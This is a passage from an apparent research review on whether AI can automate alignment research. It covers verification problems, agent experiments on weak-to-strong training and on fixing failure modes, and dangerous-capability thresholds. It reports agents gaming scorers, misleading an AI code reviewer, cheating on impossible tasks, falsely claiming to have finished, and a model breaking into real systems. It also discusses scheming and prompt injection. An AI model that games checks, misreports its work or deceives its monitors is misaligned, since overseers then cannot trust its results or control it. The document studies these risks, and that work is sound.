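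Wording affects these panels too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the survey asked what percentage of panel members would judge progress "rapid" by 2030, but the Institute presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. Someone could expect 23% of members to choose "rapid" and still be certain that those members would be wrong. The Institute later corrected its report. The critique also cites an earlier Institute survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 750,000 times lower when they answered in odds after seeing examples of unlikely events.

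### How much time a small gap leaves

Suppose the ordering claim is true and both alignment research and the easiest dangerous task fall within Davidson's gap. Then the time between them cannot be longer than the time needed to cross the whole gap, which is one year if the gap is tenfold and growth is tenfold per year.

It would probably be much less. If alignment research and four dangerous tasks were placed at random within the gap, on a logarithmic scale of effective compute, alignment research would come first one time in five. When it did, its average lead over the easiest dangerous task would be a sixth of the gap. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would give developers eight months for a gap of four orders of magnitude and two months for a gap of one. If it grew a hundredfold a year, they would have half as long.

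AI will not become able to do real tasks in a random order. Alignment research and runaway AI development require many of the same skills, so the gap between them is probably smaller than this calculation assumes. Some dangerous tasks may also become possible before AI can do 20% of cognitive work. Davidson thinks that AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned would probably come before AI that can do every cognitive task.

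Growth would also speed up. In his median results, algorithms double in efficiency every 2.9 years when full automation is a decade away, but about every ten weeks in the final year. If alignment research is among the last tasks AI learns, developers will be trying to use AI for it when the remaining gap to full automation is shrinking fastest. They would still have to test the system, run its experiments and check its findings, which could easily take longer than two months.

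## Whether alignment research requires general reasoning

How much help developers get from AI before it becomes dangerous depends on how early it can do alignment research. Elverlin expected this ability to come late, because many people think alignment research requires general reasoning. That requirement is more plausible for some parts of alignment research than for others.

### What alignment researchers do

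Leike divided alignment research into two parts in Filan's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI. One is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The other is specific to alignment, from choosing a research direction to deciding what to do after finishing a paper. He expected the AI industry to automate the engineering anyway, so he saw his team's job as automating the second part.

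A finer division shows how much the tasks differ.

| Task | What it takes | How people can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running experiments | Programming to somebody else's design | Run the code and repeat the experiment |
| Auditing a model | Thinking of situations where it might misbehave, and reading many transcripts | Easily if the audit finds something, with difficulty if it finds nothing |
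| Designing tests | Foreseeing how a model could pass without having the property in question | Try the test on models with known flaws |
| Choosing questions | Knowing the field, and which answers would change the overall plan | Wait to see which projects pay off |
| Conceptual work | New ideas about goals, agency and how AI could fail | Mostly by argument |
| Judging whether a system is safe | Weighing all the evidence, including what nobody tested | No safe direct test |

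The tasks towards the bottom need broader reasoning because they depend more on knowledge from outside the task itself. A programmer can write an experiment correctly without knowing its purpose, but choosing the next experiment requires knowing what the team is trying to find out and what others have already tried. Judging whether a system is safe is the most open-ended task, since a mistake about the tests, the training or how people will use the system could overturn the conclusion.

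### Why research might need a general reasoner

Filan suggested to Leike that an automated alignment researcher must be creative, plan towards a goal, learn about the world and be very good at thinking about misaligned AI. A system with these abilities might already be dangerous, and developers would have to align it before it could help them. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the founding of Leike's team, argues that a human-level automated alignment researcher is an AGI, and also a human-level researcher on AI capabilities, because alignment draws on general skills and knowledge. It grants that this depends partly on definitions.

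Holden Karnofsky summarised a more specific argument from Soares in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, after a long exchange with him. Soares thinks training an AI to make real progress in research, whether in alignment or another science, would by default make it dangerous. Good researchers keep asking what they are trying to achieve and why. An AI with this habit might ask the same about itself and conclude that what it "really wants" differs from what its developers want.

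A commenter on Karnofsky's post illustrated the habit with the several weeks they spent trying to prove a mathematical claim before deciding it was false. A researcher in that position has to go back to why the claim seemed worth proving. But someone in the same discussion doubted how central such moments are, arguing that the slow part of research is finding ideas that work among an enormous number of possibilities, and that replacing the wrong ones is fairly quick. If so, an AI could do much of the work without reflecting on its ultimate aims.

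Yudkowsky goes further, in a remark quoted in Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He doubts that anyone could train an AI to simulate him successfully without making the AI itself dangerous, because a mind capable of that would start reflecting on itself. Carlsmith doesn't examine such arguments in depth, but notes that they imply strong predictions about how much science AI can do without scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own). The mathematical results of 2026 are only a weak test of those predictions, because the goal of a famous open problem is already fixed.

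Yudkowsky also worries about what an AI would have to know to do alignment research. It would have to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, and think in detail about how AI systems could fail. The same knowledge could help it manipulate people or escape from its developers' computers. He contrasts this with research on enhancing human intelligence, where an AI "just needs to understand biology", although he thinks using an AI for that would probably be fatal too.

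Carlsmith answers this worry in an appendix. He agrees that alignment research covers more dangerous subjects than narrower sciences do, which counts in favour of automating a narrower science instead. But he thinks such plans generally require developers to hold back AI progress a great deal. He also points out that leading models are already trained on internet text that covers the dangerous subjects, so keeping that knowledge out of them would require a very different kind of training. He therefore considers the extra risk worth taking.

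This is a reason to accept the risk, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's point about breadth. It does show that refusing to use a standard model for alignment research would improve safety less than one might think, since the model already has much of the dangerous knowledge.

### Breaking research into small tasks

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argued that an AI can be very useful without working the way a human researcher does. In his view, an automated researcher need not set its own goals, pursue them over long periods or remember one task while doing the next. He gave the example of a theorem prover that receives a formal statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. Such a prover could speed up any alignment research based on formal mathematics, and a simple program could check its answers.

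In the interview with Filan, Leike proposed giving AI small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiments, and combining the results by a fixed procedure. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires understanding the broader research goals. Leike replied that people could describe those goals in the prompt and train the system on whether each suggestion looked good to them, instead of waiting years for the outcome.

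This is a good answer to the worry that an AI researcher must have long-term goals of its own, but a less convincing answer to Elverlin. A system that reads a description of a whole research programme and picks the best next step still has to understand the programme, even if it remembers nothing afterward.

By January 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reported that Claude was already writing almost all the research code there and reading most of the transcripts. He also reported that versions from Sonnet 3.7 onwards had passed the alignment team's interview on coming up with research ideas.

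He also argued that researchers had made progress measurable in many areas. One measure is the "performance gap recovered", which researchers use to study how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves. They let a weak model play the part of the people and train a strong model on its answers. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a test, and the strong model scores 80% when it learns from correct answers but 75% when it learns from the weak model's. The method has then recovered

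(75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 75%

of the gap. An AI can try many methods and keep whichever raises this number, without any view about what alignment ultimately requires. To measure the alignment of finished models, Anthropic has one AI try to make the model misbehave while another judges the transcript. Leike called this metric very imperfect, but the best available.

He acknowledged that his team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear standard of success and had made little progress. But he thought much of their research could be automated without progress on these tasks, because decisions that depend on research taste take up "only a very small fraction" of his team's research time. If the fraction were 5% (he gave no figure), automating everything else could make research up to twenty times faster. Models could also make up for poor taste by trying many ideas, keeping the interesting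 results and repeating the experiments to confirm them.

But a choice made in an afternoon can determine whether months of engineering are useful, so the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. In 2022 Leike himself wrote that choosing better projects could make alignment research much more effective even if AI did none of the engineering, and that he would least like to entrust this choice to models whose alignment was in doubt. A reader who replied to the 2026 post added that the engineering requires judgement throughout, too. A model writing a new program makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't practically check them all.

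### Automating the empirical part first

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- *Number-go-up* research tries to improve a definite measurement, such as how often a model cheats on programming tests.
- *Normal science* asks whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. One example is the finding that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways too. Carlsmith also puts mathematics here.
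- *Conceptual research* has no experiment or proof to settle it, so people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy is the standard example, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is one from alignment.

These categories describe how people check research, which may have little to do with how hard the research is to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. The book in Elverlin's bet belongs to the category that is hardest to check.

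People have usually reached agreement in normal science but often not in philosophy and politics. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating empirical alignment research first and using it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. His goal is what Leike called an alignment MVP (minimal viable product), an AI aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research. Carlsmith sets the bar at matching top human experts in all the thinking the research involves.

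Several of the experiments he proposes test whether AI can help people judge work that is beyond them. Developers could leave recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can recover those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether an AI assistant helps readers find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and measure how well it does on harder ones that people can still grade, to estimate how it will do on problems they can't.

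Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. He doesn't think this is circular, since people could presumably build an AI physicist without first making much progress in physics. But he accepts that deciding whether the MVP is safe is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

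### Is research easier to check than to do?

Both plans rely on people being able to tell good research from bad. In 2022 Leike argued that evaluating things is easier than producing them in most areas of life. People who could never build a smartphone can compare two, and football fans can tell which team is playing better. His most relevant example was NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions.

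That is less impressive than it sounds, because NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of papers, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The real committees got less than two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. At these rates, each would have rejected nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. They did much better on the most highly rated papers, agreeing to accept 94% of them. But even perfect agreement would not prove the reviewers right, since they could all make the same mistake.

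Leike also appealed to the widespread belief that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are easier to check than to solve. But it matters just as much here that the checking procedure for a problem in NP never accepts a wrong solution, however hard someone tried to make it look right. Proofs in Lean are similar, so people could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it. Metrics are nearly as good, because anyone can rerun an experiment and see whether the number went up, though they still have to decide whether it measures what they care about.

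When nobody can test an argument, the only check on it is a reader's judgement, and some bad arguments will convince her. Suppose she wrongly accepts one bad argument in a hundred. If an AI searches through 1,000 independent bad arguments for one she accepts, it will succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Training an AI to win reviewers' approval is a search of this kind, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* made the same objection to Leike's plan, arguing that rewarding strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer.

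The comparison with NP is weakest for claims about safety. One set of values that makes a logical formula true is enough to show that the formula can be made true. Showing that no such set exists may mean ruling out every possibility, and there may be no short proof. Similarly, one transcript of a model sabotaging its developers' work is strong evidence of danger, but no single transcript can show that a model is safe.

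Leike acknowledged that evaluating work is not always easier than producing it. For example, if people suspect that code is malicious and can't safely run it, rewriting it may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. He nevertheless thought that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because nobody who found a solution could convince anyone else. Carlsmith replied that people judge research partly by what they know about its source. A reader can often assume that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but has less reason to assume this about an AI that was rewarded in training for winning approval.

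AI may also help people check its work. In an OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws with a model's criticisms than without them. Leike's team also tested whether models report the flaws they can detect. They put a deliberate flaw into an answer, trained a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and separately asked it to criticise the flawed one. They then compared how often it recognised the flawed version with how often its criticisms mentioned the flaw. The gap was surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink as models got larger.

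Filan worried that this training might produce criticisms that merely sound right to people. Leike agreed that this was a key problem and suggested training a model to be deceptive to see whether the checks would catch it.

### Mistakes that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could mislead developers even if no AI tries to deceive them. The argument builds on a distinction Leike drew in November 2024 in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, between crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, and fuzzy tasks, which do not.

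Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can't say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognise a bus when they see one. Bowkis and colleagues focus on *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They eventually gave up the idea because they could keep testing it. But developers who wrongly conclude that an AI is safe may release it and cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the mistake.

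Two such tasks are especially important in deciding whether the next model is safe: judging what test results imply about situations too dangerous to create, and combining many uncertain findings into one estimate.

Combining them is harder than it looks, because findings can share a weakness. Suppose that researchers begin by thinking a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and that AI then produces ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong they would look just as reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The odds are then

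(0.9 × 1/1024 + 0.1) : 1,

and the chance of scheming is about 9%, some ninety times higher. Every paper could be honest and carefully done, and a hundred more based on the same theory would hardly change the result.

Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes to be harder to spot in research done by AI than in research done by humans, though human researchers share assumptions too. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the ones they don't. AI may also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes, and they can produce work faster than people can read it.

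Today's models already make less subtle errors of this sort. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger, harder tasks. However, people noticed all of these cases, so the cases are better evidence that AI makes such errors than that the errors will escape review.

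Dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones more reliably, and existing methods don't include a way to combine answers whose errors are correlated. Developers could instead train AI on similar tasks that they can check, but they would struggle to confirm that the skill had carried over.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how automated research could go wrong but do not estimate how likely this is. Leike is more hopeful because he expects that alignment researchers will be able to understand a human-level automated researcher's work in their own field. That should help them find mistakes in individual papers, but it is much less useful for finding a mistaken assumption that the whole field shares.

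### What AI must do and what people must check

The debate tends to conflate what an AI must be able to do to produce good alignment research with what people must be able to verify before they rely on it. Elverlin's objection is about ability, while the objection from Bowkis and colleagues is about verification and would still apply if a fairly weak AI could do the research.

The difficulty of checking alignment research is not in itself a reason to call it AGI-hard, because a task that is hard to check may not be hard to do. Judging how well the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much larger one may take only ordinary good sense, even though nobody can look up the answer. Conversely, proving the Riemann hypothesis would take extraordinary ability, but a computer could check a formal proof.

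The difficulty of checking alignment research could still delay it, because developers find it easier to improve AI at tasks where they can recognise good work. Carlsmith worries that AI may become good at hard-to-check work only after training on easily checked tasks has made it far more powerful and general, and so more likely to scheme. AI might then become capable of conceptual alignment research later than the difficulty of the research alone would suggest. Hacking would have no such delay, since an attempt to break into a computer plainly succeeds or fails. In April 2025, however, Carlsmith found leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, even though philosophy is among the hardest subjects to check.

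*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* suggests that developers might be able to build an AI that is better at alignment research than at making AI more capable, because alignment may depend more on theoretical insight and less on running many experiments than ordinary machine learning research does. But they would have to train it to have good theoretical insights, which are among the things people find hardest to recognise.

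## Experiments with AI systems that do alignment research

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published three studies in 2026 on how well AI does parts of alignment research. In the first two, AI agents ran projects whose results a computer could score, and they outperformed the human researchers they were compared with. In the third, AI models judged research proposals, and most did no better than guessing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first two results but little in the third.

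### Training a strong model with a weak one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents the task described earlier, training a strong model on labels from a weak model, which are often wrong. In the main experiment, each example was a pair of chatbot replies, and the models had to predict which reply people preferred. The strong model was about eight times as large as the weak one.

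The measure was again the performance gap recovered, where 1 means the strong model does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, these scores would correspond to about 65% and 79%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost roughly $18,000.

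The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, who were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so their methods may partly have fitted the quirks of the test questions. Wen and colleagues ran a better test by applying two of the methods to new datasets, changing only the settings. The best method worked for checking both mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's answers from before training, which were much less accurate on code.

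Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the weak model is wrong on different kinds of example and corrects its labels accordingly. It had scored 0.78 on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, since they tried only one way of getting the large model's own answers.

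The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics dataset, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. On the coding dataset, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which made both models' judgements unnecessary. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

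People still helped the agents' research by suggesting directions. Nine agents that each started with a different, loosely described direction improved faster and finished with higher scores than nine that chose for themselves and soon converged on a few approaches. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the true question is when machines can propose their own directions effectively, because proposing directions was the only meaningful role people had played. But people had also chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success.

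### Fixing ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on a wider range of problems in August 2026. They picked ten ways that models misbehave and, for each, a small open model that showed the failure. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours.

Each agent first read a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. It proposed a way to train the failure out of the model and wrote up the method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, posted the score where the other four agents could see it, and started again. The rules banned training data written by Claude or any other stronger model, so the agents couldn't succeed by teaching the small model to copy a better-behaved one.

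The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. A method's overall result is the geometric mean of these shares, which means multiplying the k shares together and taking the kth root. This penalises uneven progress. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall result is zero.

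Two further checks made it harder to score well without fixing the failure. The first disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Damage counted as clear if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's, so a method that caused a small loss could still pass. The second was an extra benchmark for each failure, which the researchers hid from the agents.

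| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has the information to know is false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
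| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
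| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always to audits in which another AI tries to provoke the misbehaviour in conversation. This is stronger evidence of a real improvement than Wen and colleagues had. The result depended partly on the people who assembled the benchmarks, because methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise.

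Chen and colleagues also ran an early test closer to how a developer might use such agents. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training, reached 72%. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the audit result, whereas Anthropic's training has to deal with many other kinds of behaviour.

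### The comparison with human researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested.

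The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The researchers, however, had one attempt each and could not improve their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it reflects luck as well as skill. If random variation in each score had a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about eight points too high. That would explain over half of the difference on sycophancy but little of the difference on jailbreaks. Learning from each result probably helped the agents more than luck did. Chen and colleagues therefore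 take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison between agents and researchers. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

They also tested whether agents do better when people choose their starting point. In 30 new runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, tried it faithfully, and were then free to change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, and giving five parallel agents five different human ideas did not help either.

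This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that assigned directions helped. One possible reason is that Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions that kept them from all trying the same thing, whereas Chen and colleagues gave theirs specific ideas after a thorough literature review. Chen and colleagues' agents also used a newer model. The result does not show that these agents could manage without human ideas, because every run began with the published literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once.

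### Attempts to cheat

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to search the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Some fell into more than one category:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted essentially the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent's reasoning described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
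- In 10, it built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its code, for example by planning to describe a forbidden technique as a general one.

Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three for its failure, by luckily repeating a method that already worked, and none became a reported result. Still, 2.4% is best read as a minimum, because the monitor that confirmed these cases ran on the same model as the agents and could have missed the same things. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring or choose its runs selectively.

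### Judging research proposals

Both experiments gave the agents a score after every attempt. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a task without such a score, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. A model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal the researcher scored higher.

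The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right. The models averaged 52%, and guessing would get 50%. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared the same preferences with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in those discussions. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is very uncertain. If the pairs were independent, its standard error would be

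√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would get at least 55 of the 92 right about 4% of the time. Since Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one did so well even if all of them were guessing independently.

The result is even more uncertain because the 92 pairs are not independent. They involve only 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each. If the pairs carried as much information as 50 independent ones, the interval would run from 46% to 74%. Without the four most common proposals, 52 pairs remain, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%. An eight-point difference on so few pairs could easily be due to chance.

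Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. But none of the nine models released in the next seven weeks did better, and the newest of them, Claude Opus 5, got 51%. The evidence that most models are poor at this task is therefore stronger than the evidence about how far the best one trails people.

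Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions said to focus on its quality. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Developers may be able to fix problems like these without making models better at research in general.

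The human standard has weaknesses too. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal, while others expected different experimental results or cared more about novelty than practicality. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that both they and the models might do better with more time. More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody ran the proposed projects to find out which would have been more useful.

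### Judgement with feedback

The results in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) suggest that it is too simple to conclude from TASTE that AI can carry out research but lacks the judgement to direct it. Sherburn gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research to test how well they designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote all the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn measured how much compute each model needed to match the score of the best attempt by a human expert.

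Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably better than the experts, though perhaps only slightly. These problems came from AI research in general. Sherburn chose them in advance, so the test did not cover deciding what is worth studying, but designing and interpreting experiments also takes judgement.

Sherburn's models could learn from one experiment before planning the next, whereas the models in TASTE had to compare proposals that nobody had carried out. Feedback lets an agent compensate for poor judgement by trying more ideas. Suppose one idea in fifty works. An agent that tests 150 ideas finds at least one that works with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. If each test takes weeks and the agent can run only five, the probability is about 10%. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that research may need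 variety more than taste if only the final result matters.

This substitution may become less effective as models improve. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after a model has worked for days, so agents will need many long runs to observe them. Alignment research could then progress more slowly than capabilities work, where feedback is easier to get. Judgement would matter most for the failures that take longest to test.

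### What Claude already does at Anthropic

Jan Leike's January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, describes how much of this work AI had taken over at his company, outside controlled experiments. Claude wrote almost all the research code, which people had still mostly written by hand at the beginning of 2025. It could also run standard procedures mostly on its own, such as testing a model or training it on a set of examples, and it audited other models for misbehaviour. Leike gave no measurements of the quality of this work, and he was describing his own company's product.

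The post gives one rough indication of the tools' value. In an informal poll around November 2025, managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager who would give up a tenth of her staff expects nine people with the tools to do at least as much as ten without them, which means at least 11% more work per person. For a manager who would give up a quarter, the figure is at least 33%. These gains are modest for tools that were writing most of the code, which suggests that researchers spent much of their time on other things. Models have improved since then, so the figures would probably be higher now.

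Leike also guessed that his team had made so little progress on tasks without a clear standard of success because the tasks they had human labels for may not benefit from reasoning. TASTE gives this some support, since Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when rating them one at a time.

Even on research tasks with more practical goals, models do not yet match a good employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of its staff.

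In both successful experiments, people chose the problem, defined success and built a test that was hard to game. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it, and that such failures could become dangerous in more capable models. None of the studies asked an AI to decide whether a system was safe to release.

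Elverlin's objection is based on the assumption that alignment research needs at least AGI. If today's models fall short of AGI, these experiments show that AGI is not needed to find and test ways to improve a given measure of alignment. They do not show whether it is needed to decide what to measure or to judge whether a good score means that a model is safe.

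## Whether dangerous abilities arrive before alignment research can be automated

The ordering claim also depends on when AI can do dangerous tasks. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take once a model has them. They also publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on each new model, including tests for dangerous abilities. These documents give rough dates for several of those abilities. However, when a company declares that a model has reached a threshold, it often means only that it can no longer rule the ability out.

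### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Dangerous abilities may have appeared first in biology. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to obtain a weapon of mass destruction. In one trial, people without relevant expertise had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. The groups were small and a written plan is far from a weapon, so Anthropic did not conclude that the model had definitely crossed the threshold that requires the stricter safeguards.

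In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "high" biological capability without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for such weapons.

In these scenarios a person carries out the attack and the AI acts as a tutor. Tutoring takes a lot of knowledge but little planning or independence, so this dangerous task may need much less than AGI.

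AI has already been used in real cyberattacks. In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, though it sometimes invented results. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" cyber capability. Tests on hacking contests, known software flaws and simulated networks had not definitely proved that the model had this ability, but OpenAI could not rule it out. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts this delay among the company's costly decisions in favour of safety.

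In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be "critical", a much higher level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Claude has also broken into other organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases, one of them from January 2026. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. None of the four was a catastrophe, but they show that success on simulated networks can carry over to real ones.

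### AI development, the closest neighbour

Automating AI development has more in common with alignment research than any other dangerous task does, and the two overlap in more abstract work as well as in experiments. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September for its likely effect on AI development, and one of the five tasks used a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Judging such arguments is also a large part of conceptual alignment research.

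In the March 2022 essay that proposed an alignment MVP, Leike conceded that a system close to being an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than it sped up alignment. Developers would then have better alignment research but less time to use it.

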